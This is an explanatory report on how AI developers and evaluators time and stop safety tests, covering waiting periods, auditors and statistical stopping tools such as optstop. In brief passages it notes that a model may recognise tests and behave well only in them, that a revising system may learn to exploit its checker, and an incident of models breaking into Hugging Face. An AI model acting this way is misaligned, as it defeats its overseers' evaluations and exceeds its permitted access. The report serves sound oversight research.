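Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code allows lighter-touch evaluations at set points during development, but full evaluations must have internal validity (the result reflects the model, not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result also holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Reproducibility offers some protection against discarded runs. If a model with a 1% harm rate passes the 299-request test on the developer's third attempt, another team that repeats the test with fresh requests has only a 5% chance of seeing it pass.

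According to the blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially novel systems.

The time given to outside testers has varied widely. METR received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release on 7 August, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. miclchen thinks this access period was the longest documented for any recent model. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

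A testing period set in advance runs its full length whether early results are good or bad. In a 20-day period, evaluators who have found nothing by the fifth day still have fifteen days left. But a rule that calls a period "appropriate for most" risks is weaker than a fixed minimum, and a developer could still choose to extend the period only when the results are bad.

In a measure that METR quotes, the Code also requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This makes it harder to stop testing on a vague reassurance. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without publicly defining its next safety level, outsiders had no such tier to check the model against.

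### Waiting periods before internal use

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo argues that testing just before public release may be too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that thieves could steal a model before its release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use.

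Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum testing period before a developer can use a model internally. A legislature would set the period at 10 calendar days at first and might later raise it to as many as 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or when a model has a long task or a lasting memory. The period would start when the developer files a hash of the model with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Until the period ended, the developer could use that version only for safety testing and further training.

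Any change to a model's weights changes the hash, so a developer could not retrain the model on the ninth day and deploy the new version on the tenth. The auditor would also have a dated list of versions. If the auditor published it, readers could see how many versions came before the one that passed, which they usually cannot find out now.

The waiting requirement would cover a family of models once any version was both above a minimum level of capability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model already causing damage. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

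Anthropic adopted a narrower rule later that month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, though he said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

The earlier example, in which testers take two months on average to discover a dangerous capability, gives a rough idea of what testing for these periods could achieve. The last column again assumes a reader who initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the model has no such capability.

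| Minimum period | Chance of finding a dangerous capability that exists | Reader's probability of "none" if testers find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days (Wang's starting point) | 15% | 64% |
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait) | 21% | 65% |
| 20 business days (EU Code) | 37% | 71% |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 63% | 80% |
| 90 days (the upper figure for both Wang and Amodei) | 78% | 87% |

If discovery is this slow, the shorter periods provide little reassurance. They would provide much more if automated testing made discovery several times faster.

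### The cost of waiting and the open questions

The most obvious drawback of a required testing period is slower research. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that waiting 60 days before using each new AI model for AI research would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that waiting 14 days would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock present this as a weakness of the waiting period, since Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. For someone who wants the time for testing, the result is encouraging, because it means longer tests need not slow research very much.

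Wang considered a stricter rule that would also bar the developer from training the next version during the wait. She rejected it because developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and because improvements in method would accumulate during the delay and could later produce a sudden jump in ability.

The hash can discourage developers from fixing minor faults, because any change restarts the wait. A developer that finds a minor fault on the eighth day of a 90-day wait may well leave it in rather than start again. Wang mentions the option of counting from an earlier version that is sufficiently similar to the final one. But somebody then has to decide how much retraining is too much, and the developer knows most about what the retraining changed.

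Deciding which models the rule covers is also hard, because a developer may have to test a model to learn how capable it is. Wang would penalise a developer that claims a model is not covered and later finds that it is, but does not specify the penalty. Such a penalty could discourage developers from testing further. Penalising only developers that failed to run a specified check, or that concealed its result, would avoid this.

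### What a minimum period cannot secure

A waiting period does not ensure that developers use the time well. The developer in the 1% example could finish all 628 requests on the first day and pass the model if any of its three looks at the results was favourable. A model with a 1% harm rate would still pass 9.3% of the time, and waiting the remaining nine days would not change that. Waiting periods help most with slow work, such as designing new tests or following up odd behaviour, where the evidence depends on how long people search.

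Filing many versions at once would also weaken the rule. A developer could file 20 unsafe versions on the same day and test each on separate requests. If each version had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time, even though all 20 had completed the wait.

Wang's central rule also wouldn't require a model to pass any test. It sets when a developer may start using a version, but not what should happen if the tests go badly. Once the minimum testing period is over, a developer can still stop immediately after good results and continue after bad ones. Anthropic's delay to the initial training of its next model is similar. The company postponed the start from November to January to improve its safeguards, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. The fixed date removes the temptation to end the delay before January, but after that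 the company decides for itself whether to extend it.

And if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, more days of the same tests won't expose it.

### Auditors chosen by the companies

Somebody also has to check that developers follow the rules. On 3 December 2026, six companies agreed with the Trump administration's AI task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Reuters described their meeting with the task force in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carried by The Jerusalem Post. The deadline is one of four under the accord, which is nonbinding according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

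The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so they are due to have auditors before the standards. Meanwhile, the auditors could still usefully record what each company does, but they would have no common standard for deciding whether a test had ended too soon.

A company that chooses its own auditor may look for a lenient one. Suppose five competent auditors each have a 10% chance of clearing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. If the company can consult all five and publish only the most favourable opinion, it has a 41% chance of getting the model cleared. This has the same effect as discarding unfavourable test runs. Companies could avoid this by appointing the auditor before testing starts and disclosing any replacement.

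Anthropic's policy sets stricter conditions for outside reviewers of its risk reports. They must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. These conditions resemble the FDA's advice on committees that monitor drug trials, but Anthropic's reviewers comment on a finished report and do not decide when testing ends.

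Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants governments to go further and require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could see abandoned runs and changes of plan that a visitor with three days' access would miss, but they might also come to share the staff's hopes for a launch, especially if the company can end the arrangement. Licensing by a regulator would make evaluators more independent only if the company could not choose the most agreeable licensed firm.

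Huo (2026) raises doubts about the independence of outside AI evaluators and the state of their science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's growing use of them. Even an auditor with no ties to the developer could approve a weak test because nobody knows how to build a better one.

### Evidence before audits

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the published tests. She would rather have outside groups investigate particular questions and publish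 as much of their evidence as they can.

Publication would let companies copy one another's methods closely enough to test whether they work. It would bring in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain than company staff from moving quickly. It would also let readers judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey, which gave the wording of the answers, is a good example.

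Cotra's objection is strong against an auditor who certifies that a model is safe, but weaker against one who checks how testing ended. An auditor can establish whether a developer waited 14 days, whether the model in use matches the filed hash, how many runs the developer made and whether it wrote its stopping rule beforehand. These checks don't require a settled science of AI risk. But the public may read "the company followed its testing rules" as "the model is safe", even if the rules required very little.

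Evaluators can't be fully open about their tests. METR described its methods in an appendix to its investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but did not publish its prompts or code. Some secrecy is also useful, because developers could train their models on any published test questions. Evaluators can keep some questions secret and still publish the number of runs, the results and the reason they stopped.

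## Trials of automatic stopping in AI evaluations

An evaluator that wants to publish why a test stopped can have software make and record the decision. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a free tool that does this in the Inspect testing framework. AISI's announcement, *Optimal stopping*, gives cost as the main reason. Some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and rapid releases leave less time to run them. Although AISI built the tool to save effort rather than to restrain developers that hope for a pass, it also takes the decision away from whoever is watching the results.

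### How optstop decides

Evaluators often put the same request to a model several times, because its answers vary. They can learn much less from ten answers to one request than from one answer to each of ten requests. Suppose a model always responds harmfully to a particular 1% of requests and never to the rest. An evaluator who tries 30 requests ten times each will get 300 harmless answers 74% of the time, but one who tries 300 different requests will do so only 5% of the time.

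To allow for this, optstop uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives each request its own rate and assumes that these rates vary around a common centre. If *θ*ᵢ is the chance of a harmful answer to request *i*, and *s*ᵢ of its *n*ᵢ answers so far were harmful, the model for yes-or-no scores is

ln(*θ*ᵢ / (1 − *θ*ᵢ)) = *μ* + *σz*ᵢ,  *z*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, 1),  *s*ᵢ ~ Binomial(*n*ᵢ, *θ*ᵢ).

The data determine the centre *μ* and the spread *σ*. The more answers a request has, the more its estimate depends on its own record rather than on the other requests. The overall result is the average of the *θ*ᵢ.

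The software periodically recalculates this average and its 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 97% probability if the model and the prior are right. The precision rule stops the test when the interval is narrower than a chosen width (5 percentage points by default). The stabilisation rule stops it when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. If neither condition is met, the test runs to its planned end.

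AISI overstates the case when it describes the second rule as stopping once more data would add no information. Each extra answer narrows the interval less than the one before, so the interval can almost stop shrinking while it is still wide. A developer with a barely changing interval of 0.5% to 3% could not tell whether its model was under a 1% limit.

The software records every stopping decision and the reason for it. The evaluation log also lists every sample skipped, according to Inspect's documentation page, *Early Stopping*. Evaluators who don't yet trust the tool can use a "shadow mode", which runs the whole test and records where the tool would have stopped it.

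### Nine settings on public benchmarks

*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, reports a trial in nine settings, with about 2,000 planned answers in each. In three settings, the models answered right-or-wrong questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given hard mathematics problems from MATH, and GPT-4o was given science questions from GPQA Diamond and general knowledge questions from MMLU. In the other six, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks, with limits on the length of its answers to vary their quality. All nine ran in shadow mode, so the stopped and full results came from the same answers.

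The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned answers, and 81% on average. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores from the stopped evaluations differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most. These are good results for measuring ordinary ability, though AISI acknowledges that the savings would be smaller if the original plan had called for fewer answers.

None of the nine settings tested a dangerous capability, and the lowest score was about 5%. On MATH, the score from the stopped run was about 0.6 points lower than the score from the full run. That hardly matters for a mathematics score, but an error of the same size would let a model with a harm rate of 1.4% pass a 1% limit.

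The intervals can also miss the true rate more often than they should. In simulations of the yes-or-no model, 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The simulated samples had a fixed size, so early stopping did not cause this. The precision rule ensures only that an interval is narrow, so the interval can still miss the true rate.

### Rare harm is the hard case

An estimate looks precise when all the answers so far agree. In a simplified version of the precision rule, with independent answers and a flat prior, 68 harmless answers in a row stop the test. The rule would need about 370 answers if 5% were harmful, and about 1,200 if 20% were. The rule therefore stops soonest on the most favourable result, even if nobody wanted that result. A model with a harm rate of 1% gives 68 harmless answers in a row about half the time. The interval then runs from 0 to almost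 5%, so the estimate is precise by the tool's standard but is not good evidence that the model is under the limit.

AISI built a safeguard for this into optstop. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the stabilisation rule stricter. In the simplified version, the developer then needs 348 harmless answers in a row to stop the test, close to the 332 that the earlier e-value test required. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would have a 3% chance of producing such a run.

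No score in the nine settings was low enough to activate the safeguard, so *Knowing When to Stop* tests it separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the software stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. The early estimate was too high, probably because the prior is centred on 50% and still had some influence. But at a rate of 0.65%, 120 independent trials have a 46% chance of producing no successes, compared with 0.3% for 910. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model can ever do something dangerous, one success may matter more than the estimated rate.

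That test activated the safeguard at estimates below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so an estimate of 2.7% would not activate the safeguard. A real evaluation with the default settings might also have stopped after 120 trials, unless the software compares the raw success rate with the threshold. Evaluators looking for rare harm should probably raise the threshold.

Developers also need to count harmful answers as successes, because the safeguard applies only to low scores. Its rationale is that rare successes matter more than rare failures. If a developer counts harmless answers as successes instead, a nearly safe model will score 99% or more, and the software will stop the test without applying the safeguard. Even with the correct scoring, the software never estimates a rate below 0.25% for any request, so developers cannot use it to show that a model meets a stricter limit.

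### Guarantees that survive any reason for stopping

The designers of optstop justify early stopping with the Bayesian argument that the stopping rule does not affect what the data show. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Ofir Arviv and colleagues at IBM, instead corrects the error rate by using Pocock's stricter significance level at each planned look. It also adds two stopping rules to those described at the start of this report. The efficacy rule stops the test once one model is significantly better than another, and the equivalence rule stops it once the difference between them is too small to matter.

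The IBM team tried the method on the records of 206 models that interpret images and text. Stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points either way saved 80% of the examples, and stopping when further examples added little precision saved 44%. In 1,000 comparisons between leading models, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples when the models differed by more than 2 points, but typically needed the full set when they differed by less than 1.2 points. It distinguished 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. That comparison favours the method, because it could use all 14,400 examples when a pair was close.

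According to the paper, "a user can stop for any reason, and the statistical guarantees will hold." This is right for early stops. Pocock's level limits the chance of a false positive at any of the planned looks, so a developer cannot increase that chance by stopping after one of them. But if the developer stops because a rival has launched, before the evidence reaches the required level, the test is inconclusive rather than passed.

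The claim does not extend to motivated continuation, because the method requires the number of looks to be set in advance. A developer that plans ten looks but takes twenty because of bad results should have used a stricter level from the start. The method also assumes that answers are independent and that the test statistic is approximately normal. Normality is a poor assumption when harm is rare. After 100 harmless answers, the estimated variance is zero, so a naive calculation gives a margin of error of zero and puts the model safely under any limit.

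With a confidence sequence, evaluators don't have to plan how many times they will check the results. It gives an interval after each answer, with at least a 95% chance (or another chosen level) that all the intervals contain the true rate. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build one by running a separate e-value test on every possible rate and keeping the rates not yet rejected. They use earlier models' records to choose the most informative questions, and poor predictions from those records make the intervals wider but not invalid. In some of their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more elaborate rules.

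### Audits that choose their tests along the way

These methods mostly work with a fixed set of questions, but an auditor looking for faults will often follow up whatever looks suspicious. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* shows how to draw a valid conclusion from such a search.

Suppose the standard requires a model to answer acceptably at least 90% of the time in every group of requests above a certain size. The auditor suspects that in some groups only 70% of answers are acceptable. Each unacceptable answer multiplies the e-value by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each acceptable one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Six unacceptable answers among 20 bring it to about 22, enough to reject the claim that the model meets the standard everywhere. The auditor may switch groups after every answer and stop at any time, because if the model does meet the standard, the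 e-value is not expected to rise whichever groups the auditor chooses. But the auditor must draw requests at random within the chosen group, because hand-picking failures would invalidate the test.

A model passes the audit only if a different test rejects the auditor's claim that its search will converge on a failing group within a set number of observations. Rejecting that claim means only that this particular search did not find a failing group. The paper proves that a pass shows the model to be sound in every group only in the limit of a very long search, and only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failing group whenever one exists. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on the auditor's skill, whereas a failed audit is good evidence whoever conducted it.

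The paper reports conclusions from as few as 20 observations, which is impressive, but the number needed depends on the standard being tested. Twenty harmless answers in a row would be weak evidence that a model's rate of harmful answers is below 1%, since a model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce such a run 82% of the time.

### Systems that revise until a checker approves

Automatic stopping is also useful after testing, when an AI system drafts an answer and revises it until a checker scores it high enough. Each additional bad draft raises the risk that the checker will approve one by mistake, much as repeated runs make an unsafe model more likely to pass.

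*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* proposes a stricter rule. The operator first collects wrong answers that nevertheless scored highly. Each new score then gets a *p*-value according to how many scores in this pool equal or exceed it:

*p* = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high) / (1 + size of the pool).

If the pool holds 99 wrong answers and four of them score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5%. The method converts these *p*-values into e-values, multiplies them and releases the current answer when the product reaches 20. With this threshold, it releases an answer at most 5% of the time on tasks that the system cannot reliably solve.

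A developer that retrains its model has to restart the count, but this method can combine evidence from successive drafts because it tests a hypothesis about the whole system rather than any one draft. The drawback is that the 5% limit doesn't cover wrong answers to tasks that the system could have solved with more time.

The guarantee also assumes that new bad answers do not tend to score higher than those in the pool. This assumption could fail if the system gradually learns which answers the checker scores highly. If each step can multiply the evidence by at most 5, and the distribution of *p*-values shifts by 1 percentage point in the wrong direction, the guaranteed limit rises from 5% to 8% over ten steps and to 57% over fifty.

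The researchers tried the method on short programming problems. A small model wrote ten programs for each problem. The checker ran some of the available tests, and the researchers used the rest to find out which programs actually worked. The method released fewer wrong programs too early than rules based on confidence or stable scores did, and still released answers to many problems that the system eventually solved. However, ten attempts at a short program are a mild test of the assumption about the pool, because a longer task would give the system more chances to exploit the checker.

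### Cutting a single run short

An evaluator has to limit the length of each run as well as the number of runs, because a model working through a long task by itself can use millions of tokens. If the model runs out of budget before it finishes the task, most evaluations record a failure.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per run, most of them far above the usual budgets. Scores kept rising beyond the usual budgets in cybersecurity, mathematics and several other areas, and newer models usually reached higher scores when given a large budget. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

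The effect was large in cybersecurity. About 8% of AISI's tasks took the models at least 10 million tokens to solve. AISI also estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that limit rose to roughly 14 hours. The models also appeared to be improving about 60% faster when measured with the larger budget.

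More runs cannot correct for a token limit that is too low in each run. Suppose a model never completes a dangerous task with 2.5 million tokens per run, but completes it one time in five with 10 million and half the time with 50 million. An evaluator who has 100 million tokens in total could run the task 40 times at the lowest limit and never see the model complete it.

| Tokens per run | Number of runs | Chance of success per run | Chance of seeing at least one success |
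|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 10 | 20% | 89% |
| 50 million | 2 | 50% | 75% |

With the smallest budget, each extra run makes the wrong conclusion look more precise. A rule that stops testing once the result looks precise enough would stop early, and its log would contain no sign of a problem. A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous task therefore has a reason to choose a small budget, although it may also do so to save money.

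Some of the high scores may overstate what a model can do in practice. In the cybersecurity tests, the model got automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded, and in the other tests McFadyen and colleagues compared runs with and without such feedback. Feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can usually see whether a break-in worked, but less so for someone who asks a model to design a pathogen and has no quick way to check the result.

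AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more tokens still help the model solve harder tasks. Using optstop could free up some of the tokens needed for this. If a test needs only a fifth of its planned runs, each run can use five times as many tokens without raising the total.

### What the developer still controls

If a team lets such software decide when to stop and keeps the log, the log will show whether anyone ended a test early on a hunch. If the software corrects for repeated looks or uses e-values, the team can also check its results often without raising the risk of false reassurance above the stated level.

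The team still chooses what to test. Suppose a model answers 5% of chemistry requests harmfully and 0.2% of all others. If chemistry makes up 10% of the test, the overall rate is 0.68% and the model passes the 1% limit, but at 20% the rate is 1.16% and it fails. Hait (2026) shows in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* that a single confidence sequence is enough if the evaluator fixes the mix beforehand, whereas changing the mix after seeing the results requires intervals that are valid for every category at once. In a simplified case with ten equally important categories, keeping that option takes at least ten times as much data.

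The developer also chooses the settings. An evaluator can apply optstop to a finished test, which is a sensible way to try out the tool. But a developer could use this to try many target widths and groupings, then report the combination that stopped at the lowest harm rate. The log for that combination would still be accurate, so readers need evidence that the developer fixed the settings before it saw the answers.

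The software also cannot detect whether a run is the first or the fifth. If a developer discards a failed run and starts again, each log will be complete, but the public will see only the last one. Inspect lets a stopping program record a reason for each sample it skips, but these entries don't explain why an entire log is missing.
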